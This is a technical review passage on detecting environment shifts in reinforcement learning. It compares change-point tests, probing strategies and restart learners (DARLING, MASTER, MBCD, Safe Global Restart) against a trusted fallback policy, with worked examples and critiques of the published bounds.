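The test uses recorded data to estimate the optimal Q-function separately before and after each candidate change-point, excluding candidates too close to the ends of the record. It measures how much the two estimates differ, either on average or at the state and action where they differ most, and gives less weight to candidates near the ends. The largest weighted difference over all candidates is the test statistic. To find out how large the statistic could be by chance, the method multiplies the estimated Q-function's prediction error at each step by a random number from a standard normal distribution and computes a simulated statistic, repeating this many times with new random numbers.

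To find when the latest change happened, the operator tests longer and longer stretches of data ending at the present. When a stretch first shows a significant change, the operator keeps the data from the previous, slightly shorter stretch.

Li and colleagues applied this to the 2018 Intern Health Study, in which an app sent medical interns messages that encouraged physical activity. Each week for 26 weeks, every intern had a one-in-four chance of getting a message. Li and colleagues used the first 22 weeks to look for changes and learn policies for when to send messages, and the last four to estimate how many steps per day interns would take under each policy. The table compares policies learned from data after the detected change with those learned from all 22 weeks, at a discount factor of 0.9.

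| Specialty | Interns | Latest change detected | Recent data only | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 141 | 6 weeks before the end | 8,237 | 8,108 |
| Pediatrics | 211 | 5 weeks before the end | 7,883 | 7,925 |
| Family practice | 125 | none | 8,063 | 8,063 |

Discarding old data gained about 130 steps per day in emergency medicine and lost about 40 in pediatrics. With a discount factor of 0.95, the gain was about 170 and the loss about 110. Pediatrics probably had two changes, and conditions after the second resembled those before the first, so the old data were useful and discarding them left too little to learn from. These differences are at most about 2%, were estimated without running the policies, and have no confidence intervals, so they are weak evidence that detecting the change improved the messages.

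For re-certification, the optimal Q-function is useful because it covers actions that A rarely takes. In the second and third shifts in the first table, it changes even though A's returns do not. But it can miss a change that matters for safety, because a safety test compares A with B, and neither has to be optimal. Suppose an action starts to lead to a different state, from which the best policy would do equally well but B would fail. The optimal Q-function stays the same while B gets worse.

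The test also needs data on every action. The study supplied them by sending messages at random. A deployed policy may not.

### A policy that earns well and reveals nothing

Suppose the operator has replaced A with policy C, which always chooses y and succeeds in 90% of episodes. The success rate of x then falls from 40% to 10%, while that of y stays the same. C still succeeds in 90% of episodes, but B, which mostly chooses x, falls from 50% to 26%. No test can detect this from C's record, because C never chooses x. If y later fails as well, the operator will fall back to a policy whose success rate dropped long before.

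Banerjee and colleagues describe this dependence with an information number. Let T₀ and T₁ be the transition probabilities in the old and new regimes. The information number I_π of a policy π is the long-run average of

ln( T₁(next state | state, action) ÷ T₀(next state | state, action) )

per step, when the new regime holds and π chooses the actions. It plays the role that the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) played in the last section. For a large ARL, the best possible delay is approximately ln(ARL)/I_π, so halving the information number doubles the delay.

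In this example, each trial of x gives 0.226 units of information on average, and each trial of y gives none. The table shows what happens if the operator changes C so that it chooses x with a small probability.

| Probability of choosing x | Information number | Approximate delay, ARL 1,000 | Successes lost per 100 episodes before the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0023 | 3,050 | 0.5 |
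| 0.05 | 0.011 | 610 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.045 | 150 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.226 | 31 | 50 |

Detection takes about 31 trials of x however they are spread out. Frequent trials shorten the delay, but the operator has to run more of them while nothing is wrong, possibly for years.

### The two-threshold strategy

Banerjee and colleagues reduce this cost by trying informative actions only when there is some reason for suspicion. Their method assumes that both regimes are known, and uses a Shiryaev, Shiryaev–Roberts or CUSUM statistic with two thresholds instead of one:

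1. Start with the policy that earns the most in the old regime, and update the statistic after every step.
2. If the statistic rises above the lower threshold, switch to an informative policy. In each state, this policy takes the action for which the next state's distributions in the two regimes have the largest KL.
3. If the statistic falls back below the lower threshold, return to the old policy.
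4. If the statistic rises above the upper threshold, declare a change and switch to the policy that earns the most in the new regime.

If the two thresholds are equal, there is no second step, and the method is an ordinary change-point test that switches policies at the alarm. The system uses the informative policy almost from the beginning if the lower threshold is zero.

The choice of statistic matters when the current policy provides no information about a shift. CUSUM stays at zero during trials of y, because y is equally likely to succeed in both regimes. It never reaches the lower threshold, so the strategy never tries x. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R adds 1 before multiplying by the likelihood ratio, which is 1 for every trial of y, so R rises by 1 per episode and passes a lower threshold of 50 after 51 episodes. The operator then tries x. A success has a likelihood ratio of 0.25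 and lowers R to 13, which leads to another 38 episodes of y. A failure has a ratio of 1.5 and raises R to 78, so the operator tries x again. Once x has deteriorated, about a dozen trials of x raise R from 51 to 1,000 on average.

In this example, the two-threshold strategy amounts to checking x regularly, and more often after a bad result. The guarantee on false alarms still holds because, in the old regime, the likelihood ratio averages 1 for either action. The ARL is therefore at least the upper threshold, no matter how past outcomes influence the choice of action.

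Banerjee and colleagues tested the strategy on a simulated warehouse. In each period, the manager chooses how much stock to order and pays for ordering, storage, and each unit of demand that exceeds the stock. At an unknown time, demand changes from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2 to a uniform distribution. The manager sees only the remaining stock. If there were three units and none are left, demand may have been three units or fifteen, so low stock conceals the change. The table shows average discounted costs over 1,000 runs (lower is better). The "oracle" is given the time of the change.

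| Maximum stock | Penalty per unit | Oracle | One threshold | Two thresholds | Information number of the old policy | Highest information number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 4,057 | 4,980 | 4,579 | 2.56 | 8.45 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,229 | 5,678 | 5,051 | 2.56 | 8.45 |
| 20 | 300 | 4,277 | 5,884 | 5,238 | 3.24 | 8.45 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,336 | 2,619 | 2,515 | 1.17 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,445 | 2,902 | 2,728 | 1.42 | 1.72 |
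| 10 | 300 | 2,550 | 2,920 | 2,813 | 1.61 | 1.72 |

The second threshold eliminated 40% to 43% of the extra cost over the oracle with the larger warehouse, and 29% to 38% with the smaller one. The reduction was smallest in the last row, where the old policy was already almost as informative as possible. The strategy also cost slightly less than an approximate solution that treated the current regime as a hidden part of the state, and it needs much less computation.

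The pattern fits the theory, but it comes from a single small problem, and Banerjee and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the lowest cost on that problem. An operator who has never seen the new regime could not choose thresholds this way. The informative policy also looks only one step ahead, so in a longer task it could take an informative action that leads to a state where nothing more can be learned.

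For an unknown new regime, they suggest replacing the KL with its smallest value over all changes of at least a given size, but report no results. In the two-action task, if a change may affect only x or only y, each action has a worst case in which it provides no information, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

### When the operator doesn't know where to look

Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021), in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, study how to choose actions to detect an unknown change. Their main example is surveillance with a camera or radar that can observe only a few places at a time, so watching one place closely may mean missing a change elsewhere. The observer knows how every place behaves before the change and has a list of possible changes, but doesn't know which one will happen or when.

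They require the probability of a false alarm before a fixed time m to be at most α. For small α and a suitably large m, they prove that the delay of any method is at least about

ln(1/α) / maxₐ KL(a),

where KL(a) is the information that action a provides about the change that actually happened. The best a method can do is thus to behave as if it knew from the beginning where to look.

Their algorithm, ε-GCD, takes a completely random action with probability ε in each round. It uses the results of these random rounds to update a separate CUSUM for each change on the list, and its current best guess is the change with the highest CUSUM. In all other rounds, it takes the action that would be most informative if this guess were right. For small α, its average delay is at most 8/(1 − ε) times the lower bound, or about nine times with ε = 0.1. Not knowing the change therefore multiplies the delay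 by at most a constant, but a factor of nine is large for an operator who has to react within a few dozen episodes.

For policy C, even a small ε would ensure that x gets some trials. However, ε-GCD ignores the harm its actions might do, which is reasonable for pointing a camera but much less so for choosing an insulin dose. DARLING, a learning algorithm covered in a later section, instead fixes a schedule of trials in advance.

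### When safety forbids the informative action

An action is more informative about a shift when its consequences have changed more. In a harmful shift, this tends to be the action that has started to fail. When A falls from 80% to 30%, each trial of y provides about 1.25 units of information and each trial of x about 0.06. The most informative policy would therefore always choose y and succeed in 23% of episodes, compared with 50% for B.

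In the example with policy C, always choosing the informative action x succeeds 40% of the time in the old regime and 10% in the new one, compared with 50% and 26% for B. A learner that must never deploy a policy worse than B therefore could not use the informative policy in step 2 of the two-threshold strategy. Banerjee and colleagues avoid this conflict because they maximise long-term reward, so later gains can make up for a bad outcome, but a safety constraint does not allow that.

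The operator can still mix a small proportion of informative actions into a good policy. Before the shift, a policy that chooses x with probability ε and y otherwise has a success rate of 0.9 − 0.5ε, which is above B's 50% for any ε below 0.8. But this calculation uses the old success rates. If x might now cause a serious accident, which the old record can't rule out, even a few trials could be unacceptable. A later section describes methods that limit such exploration with a safety budget.

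Running B occasionally is more cautious, because a constraint that compares every policy with B can't rule out B. If the operator ran B instead of C in one episode out of 20, the system would choose x in 4% of episodes. Detecting x's fall to 10% would then take about 760 episodes, and the system would lose two successes per 100 episodes while nothing has changed. That is slow, but it gives the operator regular evidence of whether the fallback still works. It provides no evidence about actions that both policies avoid, which a new candidate may depend on.

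## How well do learners that detect a shift and restart perform?

After an alarm, the operator knows that something has changed but still needs a policy for the new regime. One option is to keep a learning algorithm running and restart it, or switch it to a stored policy, whenever a change-point test signals a change. Some of these systems provably lose little reward in total. This guarantee differs from certification because a system can satisfy it while performing much worse than the trusted policy for many episodes.

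### Dynamic regret

The usual measure is dynamic regret. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, define it for T episodes as

R(T) = Σ ( best possible expected return in episode t − expected return of the policy used in episode t ),

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T. The best policy can differ from one regime to the next. In the two-action task, it always chooses y before the shift, with a success rate of 90%, and always chooses x afterwards, with a success rate of about 57%.

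The table compares four ways of acting over 900 episodes before the shift and 100 after it.

| Way of acting | Dynamic regret | Episodes with a policy worse than B |
|---|---|---|
| B throughout | 367 | 0 |
| A throughout | 117 | 100 |
| A, then B from the 13th episode of the new regime | 99 | 12 |
| Always y, then always x from the 51st episode of the new regime | 17 | 50 |

Running B throughout never violates the safety constraint but has the highest regret. The last way of acting has by far the lowest regret, although its success rate is only 23% for 50 episodes, less than half of B's. Regret is summed over all episodes, so its good results before the shift make up for those 50, but a safety constraint doesn't allow bad episodes to be offset by good ones.

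Proofs usually show that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, T, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The total number of failures can still keep rising. A learner whose regret grows like √T could fail completely in 100 of 10,000 episodes and in 1,000 of a million.

### The lowest regret any learner can achieve

Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that for every learner there is a piecewise-stationary environment in which its regret is at least of order

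√(S·A·H³·N_T·T).

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions (not policy A), H the number of steps per episode, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and N_T the number of changes in T episodes. The idea behind the proof is roughly as follows:

1. Divide the T episodes into N_T + 1 stretches of n episodes each, with a change between stretches.
2. In each stretch, let almost every choice lead to a coin flip between a good state, which pays a reward at every remaining step, and a bad one, which pays nothing. One combination of state, action and step has slightly better odds, by an amount ε, and the learner has to find it.
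3. There are about S·A·H combinations, so each gets about n/(SAH) trials. Telling an advantage of ε from chance takes about 1/ε² trials. If ε is about √(SAH/n), the learner can't reliably find the best combination, and loses about εH per episode.
4. Over n episodes, this adds up to about √(SAH³n). Adding up the stretches gives the bound.

The change-points in this construction are evenly spaced, and the bound would hold even for a learner that knew them in advance. It therefore measures the regret from learning from scratch N_T + 1 times. A learner matches the bound if its regret grows at the same rate, so having to detect the changes does not make a matching learner's regret grow faster. Its regret could still be a hundred times the minimum, because the constant in the proof is below 0.01.

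### MBCD: a library of models and policies

Relearning is wasteful if an old regime returns. Alegre and colleagues designed MBCD (Model-Based RL Context Detection) to keep one model of the environment and one policy for every regime it has met. It works as follows:

1. For each regime, a group of neural networks learns to predict the next state and reward, along with the uncertainty of the prediction.
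2. After every step, MBCD updates a CUSUM statistic for each stored model. The score is the log-likelihood ratio of the stored model to the current one.
3. Another statistic covers regimes that MBCD has never met. It rises when the outcome typically lies more than δ standard deviations from the current model's prediction, where the user chooses δ.
4. If the statistic of a stored regime passes the threshold, MBCD switches to that regime's model and policy. If the statistic for unknown regimes passes it, MBCD starts a new model, and a new policy that begins as a copy of the one in use.

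Alegre and colleagues set the threshold to 100, which gives a nominal false-alarm rate of about 10⁻⁴³ per step. If policy A's returns were the only signal, detecting the fall to 30% would take about 170 episodes at this threshold. But a simulated robot supplies many measurements at every step, so its statistics can pass 100 within a few steps.

The nominal rate assumes that the models are exact, but MBCD must learn them. If modelling errors made the statistic for unknown regimes rise by 0.1 per step on average, a false alarm would come after about 1,000 steps. MBCD therefore starts testing only after a warm-up, when the networks for the current regime largely agree with each other. Alegre and colleagues acknowledge that some warm-up is unavoidable, since no method can cope with regimes that change arbitrarily fast.

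MBCD was tested on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, under four kinds of regime: normal conditions, a faulty joint, a headwind and a different target speed. When a regime first appeared, MBCD's performance dropped about as much as that of MBPO, a similar algorithm that uses one model and one policy for all regimes. From about step 160,000, when earlier regimes began to return, MBCD identified them and performed almost optimally, while MBPO kept losing what it had learned. MBCD never created a separate model for the headwind, which barely changed the robot's movements, but this reduced its reward only slightly.

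In a harder test, regimes changed every 25 steps after an initial training period. MBCD's total reward stayed close to that of an "oracle" that had the best policy for every regime and knew of each change immediately. MBCD also earned more than two meta-learning methods, which train in advance on many regimes to adapt quickly to a new one, but MBCD's results varied more. In a simulated maze, both meta-learning methods did badly in regimes unlike those they had trained on, whereas MBCD recovered after a short period of adaptation.

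These results are good evidence that a library helps when regimes recur. They give much less reason to expect it to help with a new kind of failure, because MBCD starts in an unknown regime with a copy of the policy that was running when the environment changed. The operator would therefore continue with A at 30% until the learner had improved it, even though B is available.

### Restarted Bayesian detection with UCRL2

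*Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023) combines a restarted form of Bayesian detection with UCRL2, an established learning algorithm. UCRL2 keeps a set of all environments consistent with the data so far and follows the best policy for the most favourable one, which leads it to try actions it has little data on. When the detector signals a shift, UCRL2 discards its data and starts again.

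Each pair of state and action has its own detector, which monitors which state comes next. The detector runs many forecasters, one for each possible start of a new regime. Each predicts an outcome with probability

(times the outcome has occurred since the start + 1) / (observations since the start + number of possible outcomes).

The detector fires when a later forecaster has predicted the record better than the one that started at the last restart, even after the later forecaster's likelihood is multiplied by a penalty factor η. In the earlier example of Bayesian detection, six failures in a row after 900 episodes of A were over 2,000 times as likely under a new run. With η = 1/n, where n is the number of observations since the last restart, the penalty reduces that ratio to 2.3. This is still above 1, so the detector fires, but it would not fire after only five failures in a row.

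Alami and colleagues prove that if η is small enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no false alarm occurs before the change. They also bound the detection delay if η is large enough. For long stationary periods and small δ, the delay is of order ln(1/δ)/KL, the same form as the delay for CUSUM.

They recommend η ≈ 1/n and state that it meets both conditions. However, the false-alarm condition requires a much smaller η, about 10⁻⁸ for A's record with δ = 0.05, whereas 1/n is about 10⁻³. With the smaller η, detecting A's fall to 30% would take about 36 episodes instead of about 15. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the recommended setting may still work well in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it.

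The combined system's regret is at most

34·D·S·√(A·K·T·ln(T/δ)) + the sum of the detection delays

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here T counts steps instead of episodes, K is the number of changes, and D is the diameter, the average number of steps needed to get between the two states that are furthest apart. The constants make this bound very loose. With ten states, four actions, ten changes, D = 10 and δ = 0.05, it exceeds the largest possible regret until T reaches about 12 billion steps.

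In simulations on randomly generated environments, the system performed much better than expected from this bound. Its total reward was close to that of a version of UCRL2 that restarts exactly at each true change-point, and it outperformed methods that use a sliding window or restart on a fixed schedule. Alami and colleagues acknowledge that their detector is better at detecting large changes than small ones.

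Like policy C in the last section, a learner that has settled on y can't detect a change in x. If x's success rate rose from 40% to 99%, the learner would lose 0.09 successes per episode until it happened to try x again.

### MASTER and the dispute over it

MASTER, which Wei and Luo published in 2021, can adapt many learning algorithms for stationary environments to changing ones, without knowing how many changes there will be. As Gerogiannis and colleagues describe it, MASTER checks rewards against the underlying algorithm's proven regret bound instead of directly monitoring returns or transitions. In a stationary environment, this bound limits how far the algorithm's rewards can fall short of the best possible. If the rewards violate this limit, the environment has probably changed, and MASTER restarts the algorithm. It also runs extra copies of the algorithm, which start at random times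 and last for various durations, because a new copy can reveal changes that an older one would miss.

Such a test is only as sensitive as the regret bound behind it, and these bounds can be loose, as the one for UCRL2 shows. MASTER's analysis also multiplies the average regret bound by 6(log₂T + 1)·ln(T/δ), which is about 1,400 for T = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. Average regret bounds typically shrink with the square root of the number of episodes, so offsetting this factor takes about two million times as many episodes. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that in their tabular setting, where states and actions can be listed one by one, MASTER needs at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes before its detector can fire, which would take over 400 million years at one millisecond per episode.

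Gerogiannis and colleagues also report an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound. At the start of each block, MASTER draws random numbers that decide when the extra copies will run, and the block ends early if a test fires. One lemma requires the probability that a copy starts in round t, given that the block is still running, but the proof uses the original probability of the draw. They object that the two probabilities differ because whether the block is still running depends on which copies ran. They could not repair the proof. They call the bound invalid in the main text, but are more cautious in the appendix, where they doubt that there is an easy fix and conclude that the error could invalidate the bound unless someone finds a completely different proof.

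This objection needs an independent check. A copy due to start in round t can't affect earlier rounds, and whether the block is still running at the start of round t depends only on those rounds. Conditioning on the block still running therefore seems to leave the probability of the draw unchanged. But the lemma has another condition, involving the algorithm's output in round t, that could still introduce a dependence. Even if the proof does have a gap, the result could still be true.

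Both criticisms come from one group's preprint, which proposes a rival method, and the figure of 10¹⁹ episodes relies on a theorem from the group's earlier work. The figure doesn't depend on the alleged error, so if it is right, MASTER would never restart because of a detected change in any realistic run, even if MASTER's proof is sound.

### DARLING

DARLING (Detection Augmented Reinforcement Learning) addresses both weaknesses by testing rewards and transitions directly and trying every action on a schedule. Like MASTER, it works with many underlying learning algorithms.

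1. In most episodes, the underlying algorithm acts and learns as if the environment were stationary.
2. At regular intervals, DARLING inserts a probing episode, in which it chooses every action uniformly at random. It uses the data only to detect changes and never passes them to the learner.
3. For each combination of state, action and step, it keeps one record of rewards. For each possible next state, it also keeps a record of ones and zeros that shows whether that state came next.
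4. After each new entry, a change-point test such as the GLR test checks whether the average of that record has shifted.
5. If any test fires, DARLING deletes all records at the end of the episode and restarts the learner from scratch.

This reduces a change in a complicated environment to a change in the average of one series of numbers. But the number of series grows quickly. An environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps has 800 reward series and 8,000 transition series, and all of them share the risk of a false alarm.

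The probing rate involves a trade-off. If DARLING probes in a fraction α of episodes, the probes cost regret in proportion to α, while the detection delay is proportional to 1/α. DARLING uses

α_k = √(k·S·A·H) / (2·√T·(ln T)²),

where k is 1 at the start and rises by 1 at every restart. This count takes the place of the number of changes, which DARLING doesn't know in advance.

With a suitable learner, DARLING's regret is of order √(SAH³N_T T), ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. The table compares how fast regret grows for DARLING and other methods in tabular environments when the number of changes stays fixed.

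| Method | Needs to know how much the environment changes | Growth of regret | Reduction in average regret when T grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| RestartQ-UCB | yes | T^(2/3) | 4.6 times |
| Double-Restart Q-UCB | no | T^(3/4) | 3.2 times |
| MASTER | no | T^(1/2), if the proof holds | 10 times |
| DARLING | no | T^(1/2) | 10 times |

Even if MASTER's proof holds, its bound is larger than DARLING's by a factor of H.

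DARLING also has a version for linear environments, where rewards and transitions depend linearly on d known features of each state and action. Even if there are infinitely many states, DARLING only has to probe d state-action pairs per step, provided that their features are linearly independent. Its regret is of order d√(H³N_T T), again matching a lower bound in the same paper.

### The conditions behind DARLING's bound

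The tabular bound requires two conditions. The first, reachability, is that under random actions every state has at least some fixed probability p of occurring at every step. Taken literally, this rules out any environment with several states and a known starting state, because every other state has probability zero at the first step. The hard environments in the lower-bound proof also violate it at later steps, since their initial waiting state becomes impossible partway through each episode. So although DARLING's bound has the same rate as the lower bound, the two don't apply to the same environments.

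The second condition, separation, requires each regime to last long enough for DARLING to detect the change that began it and then collect enough data to detect the next one. For the task with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, and T = 50,000, the formula gives one probing episode in about 1,850. The reachability probability p can be at most 1/10, because the ten states share the total probability. Under the paper's condition, the first regime would then have to last at least 16 million episodes. Much of that length comes from loose inequalities in the proof. But a typical combination of state, action and step appears in only one of 40 probing episodes, or about once in 74,000 episodes, so a run of 50,000 would be too short even with tighter inequalities.

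### DARLING's experiments

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on five tabular and five linear benchmark tasks, for 50,000 episodes each. Changes came at random, on average every 76, 660 or 5,700 episodes. The fastest setting had about 659 changes, compared with 5 or 20 in earlier studies. DARLING earned the highest total reward in every piecewise-stationary setting and also did well under gradual drift. It took 0.83 milliseconds per episode in tabular tasks and 1.67 in linear ones. Almost all the settings violated the conditions of its theorems.

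These results are impressive, but they may not reflect better detection. The experiments used the formula for α_k, which would schedule only about 27 probing episodes in the whole run of the task above. An action in a state that every episode passes through would receive about seven samples. With the experiments' threshold, the GLR test needs at least 14 samples to detect a change, even if every outcome before the change is a failure and every outcome after it is a success, so DARLING would hardly ever restart in a task of this size. The experiments compared DARLING with other complete methods, not with its own learner without the detector, so its advantage could come largely from that learner. Larger tasks would get more probes, but a change every 76 episodes would still be far too frequent for the schedule to keep up with.

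The experiments also allowed more false alarms than the theory does. Each record had a false-alarm probability of 1/√T, or 0.45%, whereas the proof requires less than 1/T, or 0.002%. With 8,800 records, the paper's bound on the overall chance of a false alarm would exceed 1, so it would provide no guarantee.

Even if an operator probes more often, DARLING can be much slower than a test of ordinary returns. Suppose that every 20th episode in the two-action task is a probe. Probes then try y once every 40 episodes on average, and by the delay formula with an average run length of 1,000, detecting y's collapse takes about 220 episodes. A test of A's own returns would take 12. DARLING is slower because it doesn't use the other 95% of episodes. Its probes are useful for detecting changes that don't show up in the current policy's returns, so it makes sense to combine them with a test of ordinary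 returns.

### Random probing when some actions are dangerous

In the two-action task, a random probe succeeds in 65% of episodes before the shift, compared with 50% for B, but in only 40% after it. The probing policy therefore becomes worse than the trusted policy after the shift, when there is a change to detect.

Random probes are riskier in longer episodes. If one of four actions is dangerous in every state and an episode has 20 steps, a random probe avoids the dangerous action throughout with a probability of only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. For an insulin pump, a random probe would mean choosing doses at random for a whole day. The regret bound does not reflect this risk, because it counts a loss of at most H per episode, however serious the accident.

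In the linear version, DARLING starts with an even longer period of random actions after every restart, to find out which combinations it can probe. With five features, four actions, ten steps and T = 50,000, its formula prescribes about 15,000 episodes of random actions. The experiments skipped this stage, and the combinations were chosen directly.

An operator could stop DARLING from probing actions known to be dangerous. DARLING would then miss changes that affect only those actions. This matters little for safety as long as no policy may use them, although the system might never detect that one of them had become useful. Excluding known dangers doesn't help when a safe action becomes dangerous, because the first probe after the change may cause an accident.

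The operator could also use B, the cautious option from the last section, for the probes. The proof needs each monitored action to have some minimum probability, which can differ between actions. B chooses y in 20% of episodes instead of 50%, so detecting y's collapse from probes alone would take 2.5 times as long, or about 550 episodes.

Even with safer probes, the restart would be unconstrained. The learner loses everything it knew and has to try both actions again to find out which is better. If it tries them equally often at first, it succeeds in 40% of episodes, while B would succeed in 50%. Each false alarm also forces a full round of relearning, even though the environment hasn't changed.

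## What keeps the system safe before and just after the alarm?

Restarting a learner after an alarm doesn't limit how badly it may perform while it relearns. An operator who needs such a limit can fall back to a trusted policy, ration risky episodes with a safety budget, or restrict the system's actions while conditions are changing. Each helps in some circumstances, but none has been proven to keep the system safe between an unannounced shift and the alarm.

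### Falling back to the trusted policy

In the running example, the fallback works well because policy B still succeeds in 50% of episodes. With a delay of 12 episodes, the system gets only 2.4 fewer successes before the alarm than B would have.

Now suppose the shift also harms B, whose success rate falls from 50% to 20%. In the two-action task, this happens if x's success rate falls from 40% to about 17% and y's from 90% to about 33%. Policy A's success rate still falls from 80% to 30%, so its returns look the same as in the previous case and the alarm comes just as quickly. The table shows the expected number of successes in the first 100 episodes of the new regime.

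| Response | B stays at 50% | B falls to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running A | 30 | 30 |
| Switch to B after 12 episodes | 48 | 21 |
| Run B from the first episode | 50 | 20 |

If B has fallen too, switching to it results in nine fewer successes. The alarm is still correct, because A has deteriorated, but A's returns contain no evidence about B. The safe-policy guarantee doesn't help either, because it requires only that A be at least as good as B, which is still true with A at 30% and B at 20%. It sets no minimum for either policy.

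The operator could use importance weighting to estimate B's new success rate from A's episodes since the shift. However, A chose x in only two or three of those 12 episodes, and the estimate has a standard error of about 0.21, too large to tell 20% from 50% reliably. Running B gives clearer evidence. By the delay formula with an average run length (ARL) of 1,000, a test of B's own returns would detect its fall in about 36 episodes. The operator would then know that both policies are failing and would need a third option, such as stopping the robot or handing control to a person. Some tasks have no such option. For example, a diabetic patient still needs insulin when both policies are failing.

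The fallback B relies on different actions from A, so the two are less likely to fail together. But this difference also makes A's record poor evidence about B.

### Mukherjee's safety budget

*Safety Aware Changepoint Detection for Piecewise i.i.d. Bandits* (Mukherjee, 2022) comes closest to combining change detection with a safety constraint. In a bandit task, the learner chooses one option, called an arm, in each round and then receives a reward, here between 0 and 1. We can treat policies A and B as two arms and each episode as a round. The learner knows which arm is the baseline, but not its average reward. The arms' average rewards, including the baseline's, jump at unknown times.

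The constraint is that, for every round t up to the horizon T,

total reward in rounds 1 to t ≥ (1 − α) × what the baseline would have earned in the same rounds.

In this section, α is the share of the baseline's reward that the learner may lose, not an error probability. With α = 0.1 and B at 50%, the learner must average at least 0.45 successes per episode. Each episode of B adds an average of 0.05 to the learner's surplus above that minimum, and an episode of an arm that always fails subtracts 0.45. Nine episodes of B therefore offset one episode of a completely untested arm, which might always fail.

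The learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose, so it has to estimate the surplus. The safety budget is a cautious estimate that adds up lower confidence bounds for the arms chosen so far and for the next candidate, then subtracts (1 − α) times an upper bound on the baseline's reward over the same rounds. The algorithm Safe Global Restart (SGR) works as follows:

1. Try each arm once.
2. Among the arms other than the baseline, pick the one with the highest upper confidence bound, since it could be the best.
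3. Compute the safety budget. If it is zero or more, use this arm. Otherwise, use the baseline.
4. Check every arm's record for a change with a confidence-interval scan.
5. After a change, erase the data on all arms, reset the budget to zero and continue from step 2.

A second algorithm, Safe Local Restart (SLR), is for changes that affect only some arms. It erases only the data of the arm that changed. Like DARLING, it forces regular trials of the other arms, but only while the budget is not negative.

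After 900 episodes of A, the change-point test would take about 95 episodes to detect the fall to 30%, compared with about 12 for CUSUM. Mukherjee acknowledges that the generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test does better, but chose the simpler scan to derive the theory.

### The regret bounds

The price of the constraint is additional regret of order

log T / (α·μ₀)

per change, where μ₀ is the baseline's lowest average reward in any regime. Roughly, finding the best arm takes a number of trials that grows with log T, and the baseline adds α·μ₀ to the surplus per round to pay for them. With T = 10,000, α = 0.1 and B at 50%, the expression equals about 184. If B fell to 20%, it would be about 460. These are orders of magnitude, since the bound leaves out constants.

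Mukherjee also gives a lower bound for a single change. Unless α is very small, the bound is of order √(KT) + log T/(α·μ₀), where K is the number of arms besides the baseline. SGR matches this bound up to a factor of K·√(log T).

Both results are weaker than they look. The upper bound requires each regime to last long enough for the algorithm to detect the changes at both ends. With five arms besides the baseline and 8,000 rounds, each regime must last more than 5,000 rounds, even for the largest possible shifts. The simple form of the bound comes from setting the size of every shift to √(K·log T/T). At that size, the condition would require each regime to last dozens of times as long as the whole run. The simple form also omits a factor of K² that appears in the safety term of the underlying theorem.

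The proof of the lower bound adds together an existing bound for safe learning in an unchanging environment and the detection bound by Gopalan and colleagues. It sets the size of the shift to α·μ₀, which turns the detection bound into log T/(α·μ₀). That term therefore measures how hard a small shift is to detect, not how much regret safety adds. The sum also appears to count the rounds between the shift and the alarm twice. The lower bound is therefore weak evidence that the extra regret is unavoidable.

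### Does the constraint hold between the shift and the alarm?

The paper does not prove that the system stays safe before and just after the alarm. Its main theorems bound regret. The appendix restates a guarantee by Wu and colleagues that the constraint holds with high probability, but only for an environment without changes. The paper's own lemma on the budget bounds how often the algorithm uses the baseline, but only within a single stationary stretch.

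In the running example, suppose the learner has run A and B for 900 episodes each, and α = 0.1. At 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives A a lower bound of about 0.68 and B an upper bound of about 0.62. As the paper defines the budget, each further episode of A adds roughly 0.68 − 0.9 × 0.62, or 0.12. After A's success rate falls to 30%, each episode of A actually reduces the surplus by 0.15, but the budget keeps rising because A's average still consists mostly of old episodes. By the time the alarm sounds, the learner has lost about 14 successes relative to the limit.

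In this case the constraint still holds, but only because of past success. The learner has a true surplus of 360 successes from before the shift, so A could run at 30% for 2,400 episodes before the total fell below the limit. A constraint on the running total therefore gives almost no protection against a shift that comes after a long period of good performance.

The constraint can also fail without any alarm. In one of the shifts from an earlier section, A stays at 80% while B rises from 50% to 92%. This raises the limit to 0.83 successes per episode, which A doesn't reach. SLR's forced trials don't include the baseline, B, and its budget stays positive because the old data put B near 50%. SLR therefore never runs B again, and after about 13,000 episodes the total falls below the limit. If B gets worse instead, the limit drops with it, so the constraint is easiest to satisfy when fallback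 B is failing too. With B at 20%, the learner needs only 0.18 successes per episode.

Resetting the budget at the alarm is sensible in one respect, because it stops the learner from using its surplus of 360 successes to cover 800 episodes of complete failure in the new regime. After a reset, the learner must build a new surplus by running the baseline before it can explore. But the reset also cancels any deficit, so the learner never has to make up for losses between the shift and the alarm. Mukherjee resets the budget to simplify the analysis and notes that in practice it could carry over.

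### Errors in the published formulas

The paper's equation for the change-point test correctly declares a change when the interval before a split lies entirely above or below the interval after it. The pseudo-code reverses both inequalities, so it declares a change if the earlier lower bound is below the later upper bound, or if the earlier upper bound is above the later lower bound. At least one of these is always true, so an operator who copied the pseudo-code would get an algorithm that restarts after every round. This is presumably a misprint, because the text and the proofs use the correct version.

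The definition of the budget is also inconsistent. The first version values the next arm at its lower bound, but the version for SGR uses its upper bound. After a restart, an arm without data has an infinitely wide interval, so SGR can never try it under the first version. Under the second, SGR can try it as soon as there is any data on the baseline, whatever the budget would otherwise be. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, limiting the bounds to that range would fix this.

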